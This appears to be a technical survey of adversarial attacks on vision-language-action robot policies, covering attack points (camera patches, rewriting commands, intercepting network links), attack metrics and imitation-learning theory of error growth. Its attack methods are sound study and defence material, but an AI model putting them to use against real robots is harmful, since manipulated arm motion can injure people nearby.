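# Adversarial perturbations of robot motion commands and how they cause trajectory failure

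## How a robot arm is told where to move, and where the command can be altered

A robot arm that has learned its skills from data reaches an object through a long series of small movements, directed by a control program called the policy. Many times a second, the policy sends the arm a motion command, which can specify how far and in which direction to shift the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm), how much to turn it, or that the fingers should close. An adversarial perturbation of motion commands is a deliberate change that makes the arm move in a different direction or over a different distance than it would have under the undisturbed policy. The attacker may rewrite the command itself or alter the camera image so that the policy computes a wrong one. When enough commands go wrong, the trajectory fails, meaning that the gripper misses the object, stalls or hits something.

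Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to define attacks on VLAs by their effect on the arm's movement.

### From camera image to motor

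Much of the evidence on this subject comes from LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with tasks such as "put the bowl on the plate". *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes the benchmark as having a simulated Franka Emika Panda arm and four suites of ten tasks each. Three suites test changes of layout, objects and goals, and the fourth, LIBERO-Long, tests longer jobs. Each suite comes with 500 recorded demonstrations. During an episode, a program checks whether the arm has completed the task.

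The policy starts from the instruction and the camera images. Guo, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseLoRA*, a study of cheap fine-tuning for VLAs, supply two colour views, one from a fixed camera and one from the wrist, each 224 by 224 pixels. Out come seven numbers:

(Δx, Δy, Δz, Δr_x, Δr_y, Δr_z, g)

Each of the seven numbers in a command lies between −1 and 1. The first three shift the end-effector, the next three rotate it, and the last opens the gripper at −1 and closes it at +1. The controller multiplies the translations by 0.05 m and the rotations by 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. A command that begins 0.4, 0, −0.2 specifies a move of 20 mm along x and 10 mm down. *SkillWeaver* (2026), a system for generating robot training data, gives LIBERO's rate as 20 commands a second.

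These numbers set a target, which a low-level controller turns into torques at the joints. LIBERO uses a controller from robosuite, a simulation framework. According to robosuite's *Composite Controllers* documentation, the controller pulls the end-effector toward the target with a force that grows with its distance from the target, minus a damping term that grows with its speed. The target stays fixed until the next command, while the controller recomputes the force many times. On the physical arm in *FurnitureBench* (2023), a furniture-assembly benchmark, commands arrive 10 times a second and the controller computes torques 1,000 times a second.

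The arm may not travel the full distance a command specifies. In LIBERO, each target lasts a twentieth of a second, and the next command replaces it even if the arm hasn't reached it. A perturbation that shifts one target by 20 mm may therefore shift the gripper by less.

LIBERO's commands are also relative, with each step measured from the end-effector's current position. *ManiSkill2* (2023), another simulation benchmark, offers a second version that measures each step from the previous target. If the arm falls short of a target, this second version carries the remaining distance into the next step, while the first drops it. Neither version records where the gripper ought to be, so after one bad step, the same later commands would move it parallel to the planned path and leave it beside the bowl, unless a new image leads the policy to correct the error. With absolute targets, the next correct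 command would bring the arm back without any correction from the policy.

The controller also limits commands, and this can distort a command that has been rescaled. In *FurnitureBench*, a target too far away can generate excessive torque, so the controller limits each step to 10 cm and moves toward the target in stages. LIBERO's controller clips each axis separately at ±1, which *FreeSpeed* (2026), a method for running policies faster or slower, notes can change a command's direction as well as its length. Suppose an attacker doubles the translation (0.75, 0.25, 0) to (1.5, 0.5, 0), which keeps its direction about 18 degrees off the x axis. The controller then clips it to (1, 0.5, 0), which is about 27 degrees off, so an attack that changed only the magnitude has turned the movement by about 8 degrees. When *FreeSpeed* applied a fixed doubling of speed in its experiments, 59.7% of commands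 exceeded the original bound, and it widened the range to avoid the distortion.

Some tasks tolerate more deviation than others, and *FreeSpeed* sorts its pick-and-place tasks by this tolerance. Placing a bowl in an open drawer allows a few centimetres of deviation at release, and the approach must clear the surrounding cabinet. Placing an object in a basket or tray allows several centimetres, provided the object clears the rim. Placing an object on a plate, or to the left of one, allows the most deviation. The grasp is a critical phase in all of these tasks.

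The seven-number command is common but not universal. The policy in *π∗0.6* (2025) outputs joint angles 50 times a second. The interface of *Rho* (2026) supports joint or end-effector control, with relative or absolute targets. For a policy that commands joints, "bending the translation" has a direct meaning only after the gripper's movement is computed from the joint angles.

### How a policy produces the numbers

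These policies learn mainly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded commands from the recorded images. *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model with seven billion parameters, learned from 970,000 such episodes. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) point out in *π0* that high-quality demonstrations seldom contain mistakes, so a policy trained only on them does not learn how to recover from one. A perturbation exposes this weakness by pushing the arm into unfamiliar positions.

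OpenVLA is built on a language model and outputs motion commands as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. For each axis, its developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training commands into 256 equal bins. They gave each bin a token, replacing one of the 256 least used entries in the vocabulary. At each step the model picks seven tokens, and a lookup converts them back into numbers. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, ranks binning as the most common way to represent actions.

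An attack on binned robot commands can produce a wrong label and still have little effect, because the neighbouring label means almost the same movement. In ordinary image classification, any wrong label counts as a success. Wang and colleagues put the gap between neighbouring labels at about 0.007, which under LIBERO's scaling moves the target by about a third of a millimetre. They therefore wrote attack objectives that reward distance from the correct command. Their reasoning is right in principle, but their own results weaken the case for these objectives. A patch optimised only to make the correct token unlikely still produced failure rates above 99% in their simulations, presumably because the tokens it induced were often far from the correct one.

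Many newer policies generate continuous numbers instead of tokens. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark, tests seven current policies, at least five of which do this. Kim and colleagues had earlier raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1% by giving it continuous outputs, several commands per prediction and a faster way of generating them.

Flow matching is one widely used continuous method. The policy in *π0* starts from a block of random numbers, as large as the sequence of commands it has to produce. The network takes in the block and the observation and outputs a velocity v, and the program computes

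new block = old block + 0.1 × v(old block, observation)

Ten such steps turn noise into commands. Each step depends on the observation, so an altered image can affect all ten. Because the starting noise is random, identical images can yield different commands. *RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a method for recovering from execution errors, uses persistent disagreement between two draws as a warning of policy failure. Measuring the effect of an attack on a flow-matching policy therefore requires either holding the starting noise constant or finding out how much two draws differ without an attack.

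World-action models learn to predict both actions and future images or states. Li, Yang and Wang (2026), in *BadWAM*, distinguish models that forecast the future first and derive commands from it, models that produce the forecast and commands jointly, and models that forecast only during training. If a model produces a forecast in operation, a monitor could in principle inspect it before the arm moves.

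### Chunks and replanning

The original OpenVLA computes one command at a time, at about 6 per second. Most later policies predict a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk. The arm carries out some or all of the chunk before the replanning step, when the policy takes a new image and predicts again. The interval between replanning steps varies a good deal, even for a single model.

| Policy and setting | Commands predicted | Carried out before replanning | Time between images |
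|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 in LIBERO (Guo and colleagues) | 10 | 5 | 0.25 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO (Kim and colleagues) | 8 | 8 | 0.4 s |
| Flow-matching policy on a real arm (*FreeSpeed*) | 12 | 12 | 0.4 s |
| π0 on arms running at 50 Hz (Black and colleagues) | 50 | 25 | 0.5 s |
| π0 on arms running at 20 Hz (Black and colleagues) | 50 | 16 | 0.8 s |

Replanning makes the system a closed loop, because each movement changes the next image and the policy can then correct an error or make it worse. Between replanning steps the policy receives no new image, so if someone corrupts the second command of a chunk, the arm executes the remaining commands unchanged.

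Chunking also limits how often an attacker can act by altering images. Chen, Li and colleagues cap an episode at 220 commands (11 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate), with 10 commands to a chunk. An attacker who alters images therefore has at most 22 chances to act, though each can shift ten commands together, while one who alters the commands themselves has up to 220 and can change each command differently.

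### Three places to intervene

The first point of attack is the observation. In *BadWAM* the attacker intercepts the camera image on its way to the policy and substitutes a slightly altered one. Li and colleagues specify that this attacker cannot command the robot, change the instruction or touch the controller. Wang and colleagues use a physical variant, placing an adversarial patch (a small optimised pattern) in the camera's view, which requires no access to the robot's software during the attack. Both attacks change the command only indirectly, through the network that turns the image into movement, so some movements may be impossible to produce with any permitted change to the image.

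An attacker with write access to the robot's software can instead change the policy's output before the controller receives it. This requires far more access but gives the attacker far more control, because they can choose any angle and length for the movement within the controller's limits. Researchers can easily make the same change in simulation by inserting a step between the policy and the simulator. They can then set the exact size of the error and observe its effect, without uncertainty about how the policy turned an image into a movement.

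An attacker can target the communication link when the policy and the arm run on different machines. Black and colleagues ran the policy for their mobile robot on a separate machine and connected the two over Wi-Fi, which added 13 milliseconds to each prediction. To rewrite a command on such a link, an attacker must intercept traffic and defeat any check that messages are genuine. Delaying or dropping messages may be easier. A command rewritten in transit has the same effect on the arm as one rewritten in software. However, the link also carries images to the policy, so access to the network can give an attacker a way to alter both images and commands.

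*LIBERO-MOR* tests command errors that resemble these attacks but aren't chosen to do harm. Between prediction and execution, it adds random noise to commands, delays them by one, three or five steps, or replaces 5 to 20% of them with zero movement. These errors are meant to simulate worn actuators, slow networks and lost messages.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute which change to each pixel would move the output most. Wang and colleagues optimised their patches this way. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. In *BadWAM*, the attacker tries paired variations of an image, measures how far the predicted commands shift, and uses those shifts to adjust the image. This takes 17 queries per replanning step in the standard setting. Attackers can also optimise an attack on a model they have and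 use it against another, in the hope that it transfers.

Attacks also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants only to cause a failure, so any sufficiently wrong movement will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular motion. The targeted attack of Wang and colleagues drives the command on chosen axes to zero, and the arm's range of motion along the attacked axis shrinks. This gives the attacker much less control than choosing where the arm ends up. To steer the gripper to a chosen point, the attacker would have to produce a specific wrong command at step after step, as the images change.

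Every attack works within a perturbation budget, the limit on how large the change may be. *BadWAM* can change every pixel in every camera image, but no colour value by more than about 8 levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues confine the change to a patch covering 3 to 10% of the image, within which any pattern is allowed. For direct changes to commands, the natural budget is an angle or a length. These units do not convert into one another, so a small image perturbation can cause a large movement error, and a large perturbation can cause a small one.

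The budget also makes it possible to distinguish an adversarial perturbation from ordinary noise. An adversarial perturbation is optimised to cause harm, and only a comparison with random noise of the same size shows how much harm the optimisation adds. In simulation tests by Wang and colleagues, a patch of random noise raised the average failure rate from 23.5% to 28.3%, while their strongest optimised patches raised it to 100%. The results in *BadWAM* are more mixed. One world-action model succeeded in 98.1% of episodes undisturbed, 71.0% under random noise and 61.5% under the black-box attack. Li and colleagues call random perturbations much weaker, but on these numbers noise reduced the success rate by about three quarters as much as the attack did.

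The failure rate counts episodes in which the arm has not completed the task before the step limit, so it does not measure danger. An arm that freezes above the table fails every time but hurts nobody. An arm may also deliver the bowl successfully after sweeping through the space where someone was standing. Failure counts from physical robots can mix dangerous outcomes with harmless ones. Guo and colleagues, for instance, count a missed grasp, a dropped object, an unrecoverable collision and a timeout all as failures. Wang and colleagues observed erratic movements in their physical trials and judged them a significant risk to people nearby. Li and colleagues did not test their attack on physical robots because they could not bound in advance the collisions, dropped objects or movements outside the safe workspace that it might cause.

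## Measuring errors of direction and magnitude

A failure rate describes how episodes end, but explaining why they end that way also requires measuring how far each command departed from the one the arm should have received. Common measures give very different weights to errors of direction and distance, and some assign a larger error to a slowdown than to a turn.

### Angle, length and distance

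Let u be the intended translation at one time step and v the perturbed one, each made up of three numbers for x, y and z. Cosine similarity compares their directions:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of u and v on each axis, ‖u‖ is the length of u, and the direction error θ is the angle between the two movements. The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It changes slowly at small angles, so a direction error of 16 degrees lowers it only to 0.96.

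The magnitude error is the difference between the two lengths. It can also take the form of a length ratio, r = ‖v‖ / ‖u‖, which is 0.5 when the perturbed movement is half as long as intended. Action distance, ‖v − u‖, mixes the two kinds of error:

‖v − u‖² = ‖u‖² × [(1 − r)² + 2r(1 − cos θ)]

The first term in the brackets comes from the change of length and the second from the turn. The formula therefore measures both kinds of error on the same scale. Halving a movement's length gives the same distance as turning it by 29 degrees, and stopping the arm gives the same distance as a 60-degree turn.

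The cosine does not depend on length, so it is unstable when the arm is almost still, as it often is while the gripper closes. If the intended movement is a third of a millimetre along x, about one of OpenVLA's bins under LIBERO's scaling, an error of one bin along y turns the movement by 45 degrees but shifts the target by only a third of a millimetre. If the intended movement is zero, the cosine and the length ratio are both undefined. An average cosine is therefore meaningful only over movements longer than some minimum.

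Researchers also define the intended command differently. Wang and colleagues use the command in the recorded demonstration, while Li and colleagues use the policy's output for the unaltered image. *FlipVLA* (2026), a study of attacks that flip bits in a model's stored parameters, uses the original model's output for the same input. Error measured against a recorded command includes the policy's ordinary mistakes. Wang and colleagues do not report the undisturbed policy's action error, so readers cannot subtract it.

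Some measures cover the whole command, not just the translation. *FlipVLA* averages the absolute error over eight commands of seven numbers each. The gripper error can outweigh the error in the arm's movement in such an average. Under LIBERO's scaling, reversing a 5 mm step (3 mm along x and 4 mm along z) adds 0.04 to the average for that command, while switching the gripper from open to closed adds 0.29.

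Distances from different benchmarks may not be in the same units either. For the two world-action models they trained, Li and colleagues rescaled LIBERO commands by their minimum and maximum values, but RoboTwin commands by their standard deviation. RoboTwin, a simulation benchmark with two arms, also uses 14 numbers per command instead of seven. The same action distance on the two benchmarks can therefore represent quite different physical movements.

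### Normalized action discrepancy

Wang and colleagues introduced normalized action discrepancy (NAD) to put errors on different axes on a common scale. For each axis, they first find the largest error that the command limits allow:

largest possible error = max(|u − lower limit|, |u − upper limit|)

They then divide the actual error by this number and average over the axes under attack:

NAD = average of |v − u| / largest possible error

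In these two formulas, u and v are the values on a single axis. The printed version of the first formula is imprecise because it converts a difference between labels into a movement. The version given here uses the plain distance to the limit, as described in the accompanying text.

The absolute value in NAD removes the sign of the error. If the intended x movement is 3 mm, movements of 1 mm and 5 mm have the same NAD, although one falls short and the other overshoots. Over many steps, 2 mm errors that alternate between left and right leave the arm close to its path, while 50 errors of 2 mm to the left could put it 100 mm away. The average NAD can be the same in both cases.

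NAD also depends on which axes are averaged. An error confined to x gives a value three times as high when the average covers only x as when it covers x, y and z. NAD values for attacks on different sets of axes are therefore not directly comparable.

NAD is also biased toward one of the attacks it was meant to evaluate. The action discrepancy attack of Wang and colleagues pushes each axis toward the limit farther from the recorded command, and NAD divides by the distance to that same limit. A high NAD for this attack shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that the resulting movement does more harm.

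### A worked example

Suppose the intended step is (3, 0, 4) mm, which is 5 mm long, and the limits are ±10 mm on each axis. The largest possible errors are then 13, 10 and 14 mm. For a perturbed step of (4, 0, 3) mm, the errors are 1, 0 and 1 mm, so NAD is (1/13 + 0/10 + 1/14) / 3, or 4.9%.

| Perturbed step (mm) | Turn | Length ratio | Action distance | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 3) | 16° | 1 | 1.4 mm | 4.9% |
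| (1.5, 0, 2) | 0° | 0.5 | 2.5 mm | 8.6% |
| (−3, 0, −4) | 180° | 1 | 10 mm | 34.4% |

Action distance and NAD are both larger when the step is halved than when it is turned, but turning it may well do more harm to the task. Suppose the gripper has to travel 200 mm in a straight line, in 40 such steps, and the same error recurs at every step without correction. The arm with halved steps reaches the target after 80 steps instead of 40, while the arm with turned steps never comes within 56 mm of it.

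The reversal scores highest on both measures, but a sudden acceleration comes close. A step of (10, 0, 10) mm is nearly three times as long as intended and only 8 degrees off course. Its distance from the intended step is 9.2 mm and its NAD is 32.2%, so a reader could not tell from either number whether the arm had accelerated or reversed. Reporting the angle and the length ratio together would distinguish the two errors.

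### The loss of the position-aware attack

Wang and colleagues designed their untargeted position-aware attack to bend the end-effector's path. They optimise a patch by minimising a loss, a score that the optimiser tries to make as low as possible, over recorded images:

loss = α cos θ + β / ‖v − u‖

The weights α and β are 0.8 and 0.2. The first term is lowest when the perturbed movement points directly opposite the recorded one, whatever its length. The second term is the reciprocal of action distance, so it falls as the two commands move apart. Direction affects both terms, because turning the perturbed movement away from the recorded one also increases action distance. Wang and colleagues' description of the weights as balancing direction against magnitude is therefore only partly right.

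The terms matter at different stages of the optimisation. At first the patch barely changes the command, and a small turn has almost no effect on the cosine, so the first term provides little gradient. The reciprocal is very steep at this stage because its slope is β divided by the square of the distance. The loss falls at a rate of 0.2 per extra millimetre at a distance of 1 mm, but only 0.002 at 10 mm.

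Once the perturbed command is far from the intended one, the reciprocal term can barely decrease further, and the cosine dominates the loss. In the worked example, reversing the step brings the loss to −0.780, and doubling the length of the reversed step lowers it only to −0.787. The loss therefore strongly favors attacks that reverse the arm's motion, but only slightly favors moving the arm farther in the wrong direction.

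The balance between the terms also depends on the unit of distance, because the cosine has no units but the reciprocal of a distance does. In millimetres, the turned step has a loss of 0.909 and the halved step 0.880, so an optimiser minimising the loss would halve the step. In tenths of a millimetre, the losses are 0.782 and 0.808, so it would turn the step instead. In metres, they are about 142 and 81, and the cosine hardly matters. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore mean little without the unit in which the attack computes distance.

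The published equation does not specify this unit. Its symbols stand for labels that have not yet been converted into movement, while the supplement by Wang and colleagues mentions scaling and normalization but does not give the resulting units. Raw labels would not work, because vectors with only positive components cannot point in opposite directions. Values scaled separately on each axis can give a cosine, but its angle may differ from the angle in space. If the scaling halved x relative to z, the 16-degree turn in the example would measure as 13 degrees.

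*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), describes a later patch attack that omits the distance term. The researchers choose a direction that would bend the path sharply and reward commands that point along it. Their trajectory loss is the negative of a cosine, so it avoids the problem with units, but it neither rewards nor penalizes the length of the movement. They measured the direction error on the first image after the patch appeared, before the two runs separated, and most of the angles were between 30 and 60 degrees.

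### From single commands to whole episodes

Describing a whole episode requires combining the errors in individual commands. Li and colleagues do this by summing action distance over every replanning step. At each step, they compare the outputs for the clean and altered images with the arm in its current position. The sum therefore measures how much the attack has changed the commands, not how far the arm has strayed. Errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The sum also grows with the number of steps, so a failed episode that runs to the step limit can have a larger total than a quick success even if each error is the same size.

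Accumulated path deviation compares positions instead of commands. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, use it to evaluate an attack that places a small patterned sphere in the robot's workspace. They run the task with and without the sphere and compute:

path deviation = average over time of ‖clean position − attacked position‖ / ‖clean end − clean start‖

The paper describes the denominator as the length of the trajectory, but the formula uses the straight-line distance from start to end. When a task returns the arm to its starting point, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes very large.

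The formula also compares positions at the same moment, so it penalises delay. In the 200 mm example, the slowed arm has a path deviation of 26% over the first 40 steps and the turned arm 14%. Measuring the whole path instead of single commands therefore does not correct the ranking, which still treats the slowed arm as worse. If the formula instead used the distance to the nearest point on the clean path, the slowed arm would score zero and the turned arm would still score 14%.

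Yang and colleagues found that a larger path deviation does not always mean more failures. They optimised the sphere's pattern once for path deviation alone and once for task failure alone. On the easier tasks of one model, RDT, the first pattern produced twice the path deviation (0.16 against 0.08) but lowered the success rate by less (11.4 percentage points against 14.8). The first pattern caused more deviation but fewer failures for both models and at both levels of difficulty.

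Part of their loss measures a third quantity, the change in direction between successive steps, on a scale from 0 for straight motion to 2 for a reversal. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on robot safety, similarly uses the angle between successive commands. These measures describe how jerky an attacked movement is, which affects how easily someone would notice it. They do not measure direction error in the sense used above, because an arm that moves smoothly toward the wrong place scores close to zero.

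| Measure | Compared with | Taken on |
|---|---|---|
| NAD and the position-aware loss (Wang and colleagues) | Recorded command | Single recorded frames |
| Angle at the first patched image (Xiaofei Wang and colleagues) | Command without the patch | One frame of an episode |
| Accumulated action distance (Li and colleagues) | Output for the clean image | Every replanning step in closed loop |
| Path deviation (Yang and colleagues) | Path without the attack | Whole closed-loop episode |
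| Failure rate | The task's success test | Whole closed-loop episode |

Measurements on recorded frames are easy to make and repeat, but the perturbed command never moves the arm, so the next image is the same as it would be without the perturbation. Such measurements can miss serious failures even when a policy is not under attack. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared errors on recordings with 930 trials on a physical arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials and failed mostly because the arm never left its resting position. Recorded demonstrations cannot contain this situation, since the person steering the robot always moved it.

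Part of that reversal is an artefact, because Cowling averaged errors over 24 steps for this policy and as many as 100 for another, and errors grow further into the future. Two policies that are more fairly comparable, because both have a 50-step horizon, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), yet one succeeded in 38% of trials and the other in 73%.

Across 50 policies in *WorldToken* (2026), a study of robot imitation learning, lower error on recordings generally went with higher success, although it did not reliably rank versions of similar quality. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved the prediction by counting only errors at decisive moments, such as grasping, and by allowing for small differences in timing. An average over all frames mostly weights long transfers, during which the arm can often take a different route without harm. Across 27 policies,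 the changes strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be perfect. Adjusting for the size of the movements helped only slightly.

None of these three studies tested attacks, and an attack probably changes commands by more than two well-trained policies differ from each other. Still, a 1.4 mm error can matter far more at the grasp than in mid-air, and none of the basic formulas accounts for when an error occurs.

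### What counts as failure

The failure rate avoids these problems because it comes from complete episodes, but it depends on the step limit. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues list limits of 220, 280, 300 and 520 steps for the four LIBERO suites. An arm that normally completes a task in 120 steps would need about 240 at half speed, so it would fail under the shortest limit even if it followed the right path.

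The same group proposes a score that gives partial credit for delay. A failed episode scores 1, and a completed one scores

(attacked steps − normal steps) / (step limit + 1 − normal steps)

with a minimum of zero. If a task normally takes 100 steps and takes 160 under attack, with a limit of 220, the score is about 0.5. The choice of measure can change an attack's apparent strength considerably: one of their patches had a failure rate of 33.4% on a LIBERO suite and 67.6% on this score.

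An ordinary failure rate includes episodes that would have failed without an attack. Li and colleagues therefore also report an induced-failure rate, which is the share of episodes that fail under attack among those the policy completes when undisturbed.

The failure rate does not distinguish a stalled arm from a collision, but *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, at least scores attacks that freeze the arm separately from attacks that disrupt the task. The success rate can also hide worse motion. In *Is Success All You Need?*, Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) made non-adversarial changes to the camera angle in LIBERO and examined only the episodes that still succeeded. On one suite, π0.5 completed 69.7% of episodes and VLANeXt completed 68.0%. The successful runs of π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than before the change, with 37.8% more opening and closing of the gripper.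 For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. In one successful π0.5 episode, the arm dropped the bowl and picked it up again before placing it on the plate.

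## What theory says about how small errors grow

A single wrong command moves the gripper off course, and its effect on the episode depends on whether later commands preserve, reduce or enlarge the offset. One short formula covers all three cases, and most of the theorems on the subject are elaborations of it.

### Errors that simply add up

Within an action chunk, the policy cannot respond to an error. If the commands are relative, the position error on each axis is therefore the sum of the perturbations so far, and its size depends on whether they cancel.

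Suppose a perturbation shifts the gripper by about 1 mm along one axis at each of 100 steps (five seconds at LIBERO's usual rate). If every shift is in the same direction, the gripper ends up about 100 mm from its intended position. Independent random shifts with a standard deviation of 1 mm partly cancel. Their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √100 × 1 mm, or 10 mm.

A gripper that opens to 80 mm around a 60 mm object leaves 10 mm on each side, so about a centimetre is a plausible tolerance for a grasp. The random errors would exceed this tolerance on that axis in about a third of episodes, while the constant push would exceed it after half a second. An attacker can move the gripper ten times as far as noise of the same size typically would by always pushing in the same direction.

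### Adding feedback

Once the policy sees where the gripper has gone, its next command can depend on the error. The simplest model of this is

next error = r × present error + new perturbation

Here r is a growth factor, not the length ratio from the previous section. If the policy removes a tenth of the offset at each step, r is 0.9. If it ignores the offset, r is 1 and the formula reduces to the running sum. If its response adds 5% to the offset, r is 1.05.

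Applying the rule repeatedly multiplies each perturbation by r once for every step that follows it. For a constant push d over T steps, the total is a geometric series:

error = d × (1 − r^T) / (1 − r), or d × T if r = 1

When r is below 1, the error levels off at d / (1 − r). With a push of d = 1 mm and r = 0.9, it levels off at 10 mm, because the policy then removes a tenth of the error, or 1 mm, at each step and the attacker adds 1 mm back. When r is above 1, the error grows exponentially.

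| Growth factor r | Constant push of 1 mm, after 100 steps | Random errors of 1 mm, standard deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 mm | 2.3 mm |
| 1 | 100 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.05 | 2.6 m | 0.41 m |

An error of 2.6 m is more than a tabletop arm can reach. The formula assumes that r stays constant, which is reasonable only for small offsets. The arm would hit something or reach a joint limit long before the error grew that large.

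The growth factor has little effect at first. After eight steps, the constant push has moved the gripper 5.7 mm with r = 0.9, 8 mm with r = 1 and 9.5 mm with r = 1.05. But the growth factor strongly affects when an attack is most effective. With r = 0.9, an error shrinks to a tenth of its size in 22 steps, so an attack in mid-air has little effect on a grasp two seconds later. With r = 1.05, the first millimetre of error grows to 125 mm by step 100.

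*SegDiff* (2026), a method for robot imitation learning, treats r = 1 as the standard assumption in analyses of pure positioning. The position error then grows linearly, but its sum over the episode grows with the square of the episode's length. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) derives a continuous-time version of the exponential case, in which the policy's error is multiplied by a gain that grows exponentially with time.

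### Why altering the image is different

The growth factor depends on both the robot and the policy. For an arm that follows relative commands exactly,

r = 1 + K

where K is the change in the commanded movement for each millimetre of offset. A policy that moves back 0.1 mm for every millimetre of offset has K = −0.1, which gives r = 0.9. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a more general form with matrices, since an offset in one direction can produce an error in another.

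An attacker who changes the command after the policy has produced it controls only the push added at each step. The policy still sees the gripper's true position and corrects a tenth of the offset each time. Stronger correction reduces the damage. If the policy corrected half the offset at each step, a repeated 1 mm push would cause an error of no more than 2 mm.

An attacker can alter the image so that this correction moves the gripper to the wrong position. If the altered image leads the policy to behave as if the gripper were 30 mm to the left of its true position, the policy moves it right until the apparent offset is zero, which leaves it 30 mm too far to the right. Stronger correction only makes the gripper reach the wrong position sooner.

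The altered image can also change K. If the attack makes the policy insensitive to the gripper's position, K becomes 0 and ordinary errors that the policy used to correct accumulate. If it reverses the policy's response, K becomes positive and those errors grow. Adding noise to commands does not reproduce either effect, so experiments with command noise may underestimate the harm from an image attack that produces command errors of the same initial size. They may also overestimate it, because an attacker may not be able to produce every command error by altering the image.

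### Bounds on a learner's own mistakes

The formal results come from imitation learning, where the errors are the policy's own. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed a policy that chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, with a cost of between 0 and 1 at each step, they proved that

extra cost ≤ T² × ε

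The policy can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each step. After a mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covered, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, or one mistake per thousand steps, the extra cost is at most 10 out of a possible 100.

The bound is tight, since the cost does grow this way in some problems. However, it describes the worst case, and in many tasks the cost grows more slowly.

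Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduced the growth to linear by changing how the policy learns. In their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner runs its current policy and the expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct actions. The learner adds these examples to the training data, retrains and repeats the process. The policy therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. The main term of the new bound is

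c × T × ε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, c is a small constant. If a mistake is irreversible, such as knocking a glass off the table, c can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

Both bounds count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice among a few buttons better than a movement in millimetres. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can approximate a smooth function of position very closely and still almost never match it exactly. By that count, a policy that is always off by a hundredth of a millimetre has an error rate of 100%.

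### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that errors in continuous actions can grow exponentially even under conditions that look safe. In their setting, the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both without feedback and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic, and its commands vary smoothly with the robot's position.

The learner has only the recordings. It does not know the robot's dynamics and cannot practise. Its policy must also respond smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness it uses must be the same in every state. For some problems that meet these conditions, the error in operation is at least a constant multiple of

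1.05^H × ε

where H is the number of steps and ε is now the size of the error that a good learner can achieve on the demonstrations. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The guaranteed growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. If the robot's own dynamics are unstable, the factor rises to 2^H for some problems, whatever type of policy the learner uses.

The proof uses two robots that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. In a numerical version of the core construction, robots A and B each have a state of two numbers, x and y. In robot A, an offset in x would grow by 40% per step on its own, but it also disturbs y, which pulls x back, so the robot settles. In robot B, an offset in x changes sign and shrinks by 10% at each step.

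In the relevant demonstrations, only y starts with an offset. Both experts respond by cancelling the influence of y on x, so x stays at zero and the recordings from robots A and B are the same. A learner that copies this response removes the coupling that kept x under control in robot A. The learner then has to control x directly, but the recordings contain no examples of how to do this.

Suppose the learner responds to an offset in x with the command ax. Each step then multiplies the offset by 1.4 + a in robot A and by −0.9 + a in robot B. For the offset to shrink, a must be below −0.4 in robot A but above −0.1 in robot B. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the offset grow by 15% a step in both. The initial offset comes from another part of the construction, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

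In a simulation of such a system, random commands caused larger errors than any of the learned policies at first, but smaller ones by the end. The robot itself was stable, so the growth came from the learner's feedback. Simchowitz and colleagues also describe ways to avoid exponential growth. A policy with memory can identify which robot it is controlling, and one that alternates between two responses can stabilize either robot. Plain imitation also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the expert's path.

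Zhang and colleagues propose widening this range by disturbing the robot during some demonstrations while recording the command the expert intended, so the data include recoveries. Unlike DAgger, this needs only one round of data collection.

### Action chunking

Chunking can also prevent exponential error growth, because it makes the policy react less often. Zhang and colleagues proved that if disturbances die away without feedback, and the policy executes long enough chunks, its error in operation is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, however long the episode. Each chunk gives errors time to shrink before the policy can react badly to them. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first command does not have this effect.

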